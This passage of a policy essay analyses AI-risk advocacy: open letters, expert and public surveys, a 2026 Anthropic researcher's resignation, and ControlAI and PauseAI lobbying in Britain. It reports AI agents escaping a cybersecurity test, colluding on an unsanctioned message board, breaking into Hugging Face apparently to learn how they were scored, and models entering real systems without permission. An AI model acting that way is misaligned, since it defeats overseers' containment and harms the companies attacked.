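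A little over ten months after the statement's launch, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill with a similar aim. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model that its president said might count as artificial general intelligence, so the statement had evidently not slowed that company.

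It is hard to tell how much the letters contributed to the bill, which has not become law. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, does not mention the statement. It cites recent cases in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their developers' control and hacked other companies. But Sanders does rely on the same scientists. Kashmir Reader describes a post in which Sanders quoted Bengio, cited Hinton and complained that Congress had done nothing since experts signed the 2023 letter. The hacking may have prompted him to act, with the letters mainly providing experts to quote.

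### The newest letters

Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a 2026 petition, is led by video creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them. Signatories call for a global slowdown "alongside a chorus of experts", which gives scientists a secondary role. The form asks for a postcode so that the organisers can send each signature to the signer's own representative, who has a reason to care about a constituent's view even if they have never heard of Hinton.

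Other organisers again sought signatures from people with technical knowledge. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies petitioned governments to slow the industry down. That October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to isolate such systems from outside networks at first. This is a much narrower request than a ban on superintelligence, and officials could check whether a developer had complied.

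The letter still met resistance. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) noted that the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said four days earlier that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. LeCun did not sign the letter and has argued that the recent security incidents mostly reflect engineering failures.

### What a list of names can prove

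The AIDS activists learned enough science to argue with scientists. Organising an open letter is much quicker because the organiser relies on the signatories' expertise, but the campaign then depends on people it does not control. Hinton might change his mind or decline to support the next demand. An official who listened because two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award signed may hear from the third, LeCun, that they are wrong.

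Citing researchers to gain credibility can also backfire if they object. The first footnote of the pause letter cited a well-known paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others as evidence that AI poses profound risks. The same year, Bender co-wrote an article in *Scientific American* that urged readers to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype".

A long list of signatures doesn't show how many scientists disagree. In a field of 20,000 researchers, organisers who reach half the field can collect 1,000 signatures if 10% of researchers share the letter's view. If 50% share it, they can collect the same number by reaching only a tenth of the field. A list that includes Hinton and Bengio does show that serious scientists hold the view, which matters to a group that officials associate with science fiction. But officials need a survey to learn how common the view is.

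### How much AI experts disagree

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers included several questions about extinction. One was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 people who received that wording gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

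A 5% chance of extinction is ample reason to call the problem a global priority, so the survey supports the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement fairly well. It provides less support for a ban. The case for a ban also depends on what people would lose by waiting, whether the ban would work and whether rival countries would obey it, and expertise in machine learning does not settle those questions.

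For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 responses. He found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a tool that its users could control and switch off, while the other expected advanced AI to act as an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself.

In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Because the two figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. A scientist who thinks that a danger deserves attention but that campaigners exaggerate it might well sign a one-sentence statement about priorities and refuse to sign a call for a ban.

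On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. There were only about ten safety researchers, and most came from a single fellowship programme. Because the response rate was 10%, the survey is better evidence of how opinions divide than of how many experts hold each view.

Respondents who knew least about AI safety research were the least worried. Nearly two-thirds of the sample had never heard of, or had only heard of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that advocates should explain the basic concepts better. That may help, but people have little reason to study an idea they find implausible, so scepticism may partly explain their ignorance.

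Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event at which Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The groups were small, the audience chose to come, and Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk. But if the pattern holds, a speaker could persuade much of an audience without persuading the specialists an official would consult.

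### How far the public trusts AI scientists

Scientists' signatures lend an open letter only as much credibility as the scientists themselves have. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports how American adults view AI scientists. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg centre surveyed samples of about 1,500 to 1,700 people between 2023 and 2025. Respondents rated scientists on 13 items, which the researchers grouped into five dimensions: credibility, prudence, lack of bias, self-correction and benefit. The table gives seven of the items, scored from 1 to 5, where higher is better.

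| Item | AI scientists (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) | Scientists in general (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.24 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.50 | 3.87 |
| Catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.37 |

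Americans doubt AI scientists' trustworthiness more than their expertise. AI scientists scored 0.26 points below scientists in general on competence, but 0.59 points below on trustworthiness. They scored lowest on unintended consequences. Opinions stayed about the same from 2024 to 2025, even though more people had started using AI.

The survey's low ratings of AI scientists may not apply to those who sign open letters, because it did not ask about scientists who warn of danger. It asked about AI scientists as a whole, and many respondents may have pictured the people who build the products. Respondents who gave low ratings because AI has unintended consequences already share part of the letter writers' concern, and they might trust an AI scientist more for criticising the industry.

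The gap between liberals and conservatives was 1.32 points for climate scientists and 0.85 for scientists in general, but only 0.28 for AI scientists in 2025. This is clearly good for advocates. A letter from climate scientists reaches a public that has already taken sides, but AI scientists could still address both parties, at least when Walter and colleagues asked.

### Whether the messenger matters

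*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested whether a scientist's name makes a message more persuasive, which surveys of trust cannot show. The study had 2,142 American participants, who read a text from either a scientist or a journalist saying that AI was good or bad for the environment, except for a control group that read nothing.

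The content of the text affected people's views far more than the messenger did. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a journalist. The positive text raised it by about 20 points from either source. The messenger made a statistically significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for fridges with AI features. Researchers who run twenty such tests should expect about one false positive, so this result may well be noise. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on home heating by Hafner and others, which compared four types of messenger and found that the choice did not matter.

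The experiment doesn't show that campaigners can do without scientists. The journalist was reporting on scientists' findings, so both versions drew on scientific authority. The most relevant comparison for an AI risk group would be between a scientist and an activist with no credentials. People also have some idea of what electricity use is and how someone might measure it, but they may rely more on the speaker's standing when the claim is about human extinction. And an official who repeats a claim may have to defend it, while a member of the public reading a paragraph online risks nothing by believing it.

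The experiment suggests that a group addressing the general public should care at least as much about its message as about who delivers it. Eminent signatories are probably more useful for getting the attention of officials and journalists, who decide whom to listen to before hearing the argument.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics think the message itself does damage. Kayser-Bril, writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. Tobacco executives answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, talk about enormous future dangers, which makes today's harms look small and suggests that only the makers of these systems can control them.

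His evidence is mostly about timing. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 had not listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. The two letters of 2023 and von der Leyen's speech followed, and he writes that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

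This sequence fits Kayser-Bril's theory but does not show that the warnings caused the weakening. Companies and governments had other reasons to want a lighter law, including fear of falling behind the United States. He also attributes the May 2023 statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but the Center for AI Safety organised it, and other signatories such as Bengio and Hinton had no AI products to protect from regulation. He has better support for his observation that executives who warned of catastrophe carried on as before.

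Others have made the objection without accusing anyone of deliberate distraction. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts a House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

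Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants in the treatment groups read five news headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

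The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave the objection some support, because ratings of the impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

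This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But a parliamentary committee with time for only one topic has to choose between them in a way that a reader does not. The experiments did not measure how officials spend their time. Nor did they measure what happens when a newspaper runs an article about extinction instead of one about a biased hiring system, because participants did not have to give up one story to read the other.

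They also don't show whether companies benefit. An AI company may use talk of future catastrophe to win meetings with ministers and argue for voluntary rules, even if voters remain just as worried about discrimination. To test that, researchers would need to compare hearings, amendments and enforcement budgets from before and after legislators took up extinction risk, and find out what the companies asked for in the meetings.

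## An Anthropic researcher's public resignation, September 2026

Jacob Coxon was 27 and almost unknown outside the AI industry when he resigned from Anthropic, yet his warning reached far more people than those of senior researchers who had quit before him. Open letters, by contrast, depend on signatories who are already famous.

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns to predict text, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he announced his departure in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September, California time. It was already 9 September in Europe, which is probably why sources give both dates.

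### What Coxon said

Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by about 2030. He was leaving the industry, and he urged researchers at the AI companies to think about whether to stay.

Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the researcher did not call the companies' safety work fake. He argued that researchers can see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he thought preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.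 That is close to what PauseAI wants now.

Coxon was predicting where the race would lead, and he did not accuse Anthropic of a specific breach. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The word "whistleblower" in the headline is therefore a little misleading.

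### What his colleagues and the chief executives said

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He replied on X that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

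Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, while Coxon's ends in about 2030, so Hubinger confirmed the fear but not the date. All three colleagues also work on safety. In Field's survey, safety researchers were much more worried than other people in industry, so the three colleagues' replies do not show how many of Anthropic's staff agree.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". He published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which paddo describes as a plan to keep building. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed developing ways to "pace" the most advanced AI. Amodei and Coxon apparently agreed about much of the danger but disagreed about whether someone who sees it should keep building the technology.

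### How far the posts spread

The announcement had more than 115 million views within a day, 169 million by 13 September and 173 million by 25 September. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) gives the early figure as more than 100 million people, but X counts each time it shows a post, so one person can be counted several times.

Earlier departures had attracted much less attention on X. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares both men with Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and reached about 1 million views in 48 hours. Sharma wrote that the "world is in peril" and, according to *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world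 is in peril’* (Semafor, 2026), described constant pressure on his team "to set aside what matters most". *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers left OpenAI in the same week.

A huge audience is not evidence that Coxon was right. Lichtenberg describes two ways a claim can spread regardless of its truth. In an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. In an information cascade, people sensibly copy those who spoke before them.

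For example, suppose each person has a private hunch about whether a warning is right, and these hunches are correct two times in three. The first two people to comment both follow their hunches and say it is right. A third person has the opposite hunch, but she sees she is outnumbered two to one, so she agrees with them. Everyone after her is in the same position and also agrees, whatever their own hunch. A million endorsements could then reflect the judgement of two people.

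Johnston prefers the term "preference cascade", meaning that people reveal a view they already held once they see others doing so. The Center for AI Safety sought a similar effect with its one-sentence statement in 2023. This explanation fits Hubinger well, since he wrote about what he and his colleagues already believed, but it probably fits less well with members of the public who had never thought about the subject.

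### The July break-in at Hugging Face

Coxon's readers had already seen AI systems escape their developers' control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test calculated their scores.

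MPR News reported that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, within roughly a week of each other, that models had escaped from tests and entered real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their tests. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, then sent a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, introduced the letter with the line "After the warning shots come the pleas" and put the number of employees at about 1,337.

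Political scientists call an event like the break-in a focusing event. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines this as a sudden, rare event that does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Such an event can make an earlier warning look right. It also helps groups without industry power, because a company has less time to frame the problem before others hear of it. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), cautioned that focusing events rarely put a subject on the agenda by themselves and usually strengthen a worry that people already have.

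The break-in fits Birkland's definition much better than the resignation. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the resignation as a "hazard" because it had harmed nobody. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, offered an explanation of what the summer's incidents meant. According to BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* (2026), he found some hope in the break-in because he thought it might make the companies more willing to slow down together.

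Sharma's resignation from Anthropic, before the break-in, drew less than a hundredth as many views as Coxon's, which suggests that the break-in mattered. But Coxon's message was also blunter, and senior colleagues endorsed it within a day. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. This made his claims about systems that would soon be superhuman easier to believe.

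Lichtenberg gives most weight to the growing opposition to data centres, which became a majority view in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought it was not good to build them rapidly. This opposition could explain why people were ready to hear criticism of AI companies, but people who worry about electricity bills don't necessarily believe that AI could kill everyone.

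### Why people believe a warning from inside

Psychologists have found that speakers are more persuasive when they seem to argue against their own interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams gave students an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal had little influence when he argued that the courts should have less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued that they should have more.

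Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, explained why this might happen. A listener may suspect that a speaker's background has given them a one-sided view of the facts, or that they know the facts but are unwilling to state them. Neither suspicion can explain why a speaker would say the opposite of what their background or audience would predict, so the listener is more likely to conclude that the statement reflects the facts.

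Listeners would normally expect an AI company's employee to play down the danger, because the employee chose to work on the technology and has a salary and perhaps shares to protect. They expect a campaigner at PauseAI to warn about AI, so the campaigner's warning tells them much less than the employee's would.

The effect depends on what the audience thinks the speaker stands to gain. Critics say AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. Someone who believes this will think an Anthropic researcher who warns of extinction is helping Anthropic.

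### What Coxon gave up

Coxon answered this charge by saying that he had left before any of his shares vested, or became his to keep. He said he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees must stay for six before any shares vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. Other researchers who had resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably kept their shares.

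The timing is good evidence that Coxon was sincere. Someone who wanted attention could have waited two months, kept some shares and posted the same warning. He also gave up his salary and, if he keeps his word, a career in a very well-paid industry. But Mills does not say how much the shares were worth, and Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could still benefit if talk of dangerous AI raises the value of every leading company.

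His short stay at Anthropic made his sacrifice clear, but it also limited what he could have learned about the company. He is a better witness to the mood among researchers at the two companies than to how Anthropic makes safety decisions.

Hubinger, Marks and Benton still worked at Anthropic, so their replies help to fill that gap. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and few companies would want a senior scientist to announce then that the company has no plan for its biggest safety problem. On the other hand, Anthropic has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading companies, so frankness about danger also suits its image. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) rejected the charge of hype because dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened in private conversations over several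 months. Private fear is harder to explain as marketing, although readers have to trust the reporters' account of it.

This evidence makes it hard to dismiss the fear as just a sales pitch, but it does not show that extinction is likely. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and neither he nor Coxon offered a calculation that an outsider could check.

### What happened to public concern

Before the resignation, many Americans thought AI might be catastrophic but few thought it was an urgent political issue. In a poll by The Argument, a quarter of voters thought humanity could go extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. One commentator there worried that it would take a crisis to make AI a higher priority for the public.

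Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, had tracked throughout the year how important people considered AI. In its survey of 8,559 people on 22–25 January, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the previous year (Blue Rose Research, 2026). In March, the firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) put it 30th of 40. The question was "Which of these issues do you believe is the most important facing America today?" The firm used maxdiff, a method in which people see a series of short lists and pick the most and least important item on each.

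Johnston says that after the resignation, Blue Rose polling suggested AI's salience had risen more in a week than in the past year. He does not give the question's wording or the poll's dates, so it is unclear whether the firm asked the same question as before. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, had already called an earlier Blue Rose report on AI a Democratic messaging document, because its last slide identified the rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". That is a good reason to be careful with the firm's tests of political messages, but a weaker reason to doubt a ranking of issues that used the same method each time.

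Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported a poll of 1,502 registered voters that September. AI ranked last of 13 issues, although half the voters thought it was moving too fast. Some or all of the interviews may have taken place before Coxon's posts. Even if they took place afterwards, both polls could be right, because an issue that starts near the bottom can rise quickly and still rank low. Senators had little reason to think AI would decide votes in November.

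### Which bills and demands followed

Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had recently introduced a bill to regulate advanced models, said it was "past time for Congress to get off the sidelines". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

The most ambitious proposal was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. BetaKit wrote on 9 September that Sanders had already introduced a ban, but Sanders wrote that day that he would "soon be introducing" one, so the bill came later in September, after the resignation. The idea for it almost certainly predated the resignation, since Lichtenberg wrote on 10 September that Sanders "has been working to introduce" the legislation, and the sponsors'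 announcement cited the summer's escapes.

The Act would also outlaw any system with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the Act would cover systems that already exist. The article also reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Coxon had warned about such AI, but it also worried many other people, so Casar's position does not show that Coxon influenced him.

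Congress has not passed the Act. Janssen (2026) contrasted politicians' calls for immediate action with the large sums that rival technology super PACs had spent that year, in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* President Donald Trump may be a bigger obstacle. In September, he posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Baumgartner and colleagues found that policy seldom changes unless the administration pushes for it.

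California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The state could have made that case even if Coxon had not resigned. Likewise, AI company employees had asked for "pacing" in July, so Amodei, Altman and Musk were endorsing an existing idea in September.

The resignation's clearest direct effects were the statements from Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Amodei, because all four responded to Coxon by name. The resignation probably also caused much of the sudden rise in attention. But the chief executives' comments made the story bigger, and their influence cannot be separated from Coxon's in polls taken afterwards.

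### What outside groups gained from an insider

Outside groups gained a larger audience and better evidence that the people building AI are afraid of it. An organisation that had struggled to be taken seriously could now quote a current Anthropic scientist instead of asking officials to trust its own judgement. The Center for AI Safety led its 15 September newsletter with the resignation, writing in the headline that it "Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye". That week Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat, launched a new organisation. The poll that Gold reported was commissioned for it. Bores probably began preparing before Coxon resigned, but the launch came when journalists were unusually interested.

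Coxon also became a spokesman for advocates who had not chosen him. He told Mills that the word "doom" was "kind of silly", but said in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) that AI development "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'". Groups that had spent years trying to persuade officials that extinction risk was not science fiction may not have welcomed the comparison. His remark that Anthropic had not yet compromised on safety was also useful to anyone arguing that the company needed no new law.

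A chief executive who agrees with a warning can make it more believable while steering the response towards something the company can accept. Coxon's posts drew attention to the danger, and within days Amodei was explaining what to do about it. "Pacing" leaves the companies in business and gives them a large part in deciding the speed of development, whereas Stop AI and the sponsors of the Act want development to halt. The attention Coxon's posts drew also brought opponents, including [an organised campaign against the advocates](#).

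AIDS activists could run their own drug trial, but outsiders such as PauseAI cannot make an Anthropic researcher publicly resign or decide when one will. The researchers have more power. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes how competition to hire them has let some criticise their employers in public and push for stronger oversight. It links their influence to OpenAI president Greg Brockman's decision to abandon plans for a further $25 million in political spending.

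By law, a company must describe the main risks to investors in a prospectus before it sells shares to the public. Fortune (2026) noted that for Anthropic and OpenAI these might include existential risks. The technology investor Azeem Azhar called this the best test of whether Anthropic believed its own warnings. Campaigners can quote a prospectus without waiting for anyone to resign. However, lawyers write it partly to protect the company from being sued, so a long list of dangers is weaker evidence of fear than a researcher's decision to leave.

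## ControlAI and PauseAI in the British Parliament

Anyone can ask a British lawmaker for a meeting, including groups outside the AI industry. ControlAI began requesting meetings in late 2024, and more than 125 lawmakers have since backed its statement on superintelligence. In August 2025, PauseAI persuaded about 60 lawmakers to accuse Google DeepMind of breaking a safety promise.

### How ControlAI recruits lawmakers

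García Martínez, who runs the campaign, describes its method in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The campaign started with no contacts in Parliament. Two members of staff usually meet one lawmaker, explain why scientists fear losing control of superintelligent systems, and ask the lawmaker to support a short public statement. The statement opens with the 2023 warning that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

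Most of this wording makes signing easier. Lawmakers can point to the scientists instead of claiming to understand the danger themselves, and a Labour MP who signs is asking for something Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto. But the word "extinction" makes signing harder. MPs and aides who saw an early text told ControlAI that nobody would sign it, but ControlAI kept the word.

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez held more than 150 meetings. Of these, 140 were first briefings, 126 with a lawmaker and 14 with staff only. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. Once ControlAI had 40 or 50 supporters, they began introducing it to colleagues, and recruitment sped up.

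*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza) reports that 125 lawmakers had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Among lawmakers who did not support the campaign before their meeting, about 48.5% signed afterwards. Two members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI wrote the article, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 supporters that July. That figure may well have come from ControlAI too, but the campaign names supporters on its website, so a false claim would be easy to expose.

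The article ranks ControlAI among the fastest and cheapest of the British campaigns it examined. The table shows three of the eight comparisons, and its last column gives the number of MPs divided by the time taken.

| Campaign | What lawmakers supported | Supporters | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | About 35 |
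| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 246, including 192 MPs | 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | About 118 |

ControlAI's total looks large partly because it includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Among MPs, it recruited no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge. Matching Zero Hour is still a good result, because ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament and many lawmakers had never considered its subject, while every MP already knew about the other campaigns' subjects.

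### Lobbying as help for busy legislators

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them. People often think of lobbying instead as persuasion, or as a trade of money for votes. Legislators care about many issues but have too little time and staff to make progress on them all. When a lobbyist supplies research, draft amendments or news of how colleagues will vote, an issue takes less effort, so the legislator does more about it. The same help is no use to an opponent, who does not want progress on that issue.

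García Martínez found that many British lawmakers have only two to five staff, which gives them good reason to accept such help. Suppose an MP's office can spare five hours a week for AI, and a sound amendment takes 60 hours to write from scratch. The office would need twelve weeks, and the bill might pass before then. If an outside group supplies a draft that takes five hours to check, the MP can propose it within a week.

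Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, has accepted its help with legislation at least twice. In March 2026 he wrote an amendment to a cyber security bill with ControlAI's input. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. In September he introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

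### Whether the meetings change minds

The 48.5% success rate does not show that ControlAI persuaded anyone, because lawmakers who accept a meeting may already agree. Suppose ControlAI writes to 1,000 lawmakers, of whom 100 already share its worry, and meets 50 of those 100 and 54 of the other 900. If only the 50 sympathisers sign, 48% of the lawmakers it met will have signed without changing their minds.

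The published figures also suggest that many supporters did not need a meeting to sign. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings by May 2026, and a success rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 of the 125 signatures. The other 47 or so supporters would have signed by email or before their meeting began. lgonza credits only five to ten signatures to the emails that constituents sent with ControlAI's online tool. The rest of this group may have been persuaded by colleagues or agreed from the start.

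Some lawmakers clearly learned something. García Martínez says they were very surprised to hear that when an AI system deceives its users, no engineer programmed it to. ControlAI could measure its influence better by inviting lawmakers in random order, then checking a few months later whether those already invited had signed at a higher rate than those still waiting.

If Hall and Deardorff are right, though, a lobbyist can achieve a lot without converting anyone. An MP who has privately worried about AI for years can do little alone, but can act with a draft bill and a list of colleagues who feel the same way. The selection problem is much more serious for anyone who treats the signatures as evidence that Parliament is coming to share ControlAI's view, because the roughly 7% of MPs who had signed by May may have been the easiest to recruit.

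### Whose information officials use

The help is useful only if lawmakers trust it, and they may not trust a campaign group as readily as a company. The best evidence comes from the United States, and it mostly measures whether officials use outside advice rather than whether they trust it. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, compared almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 proposed federal rules with the changes that agencies made. Agencies appeared to move the final rules towards what businesses had asked for, but not towards what other commenters wanted. Officials may have trusted businesses more, or businesses may have supplied more of the technical detail that officials needed.

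For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed about 100 senior congressional aides. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information had a more distorted view of what their constituents wanted. Aides choose whom to listen to, so the groups may not have caused the mistakes. But the finding suggests that citizens' groups could fill a gap in what legislators hear.

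In Britain, the AI industry has far more access to ministers than non-industry groups do. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department then responsible for AI policy, Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, while all non-industry voices together had 28. A minister may meet Google because it has the models, whether or not the minister trusts it. ControlAI concentrated on MPs and peers outside the government, whose meetings nobody has to disclose, so we cannot tell how often companies met them too.

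### The letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI's letter to Google DeepMind depended much less on lawmakers trusting PauseAI's knowledge of AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other leading companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish information about their models' capabilities and risks and to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in testing them.

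Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without details of its safety testing. PauseAI says that a month later Google published a "barebones" model card (a document describing a model and its tests) that did not mention outside testing. Google then added a vague reference to "external testers" but would not tell a journalist whether any government had taken part in the testing.

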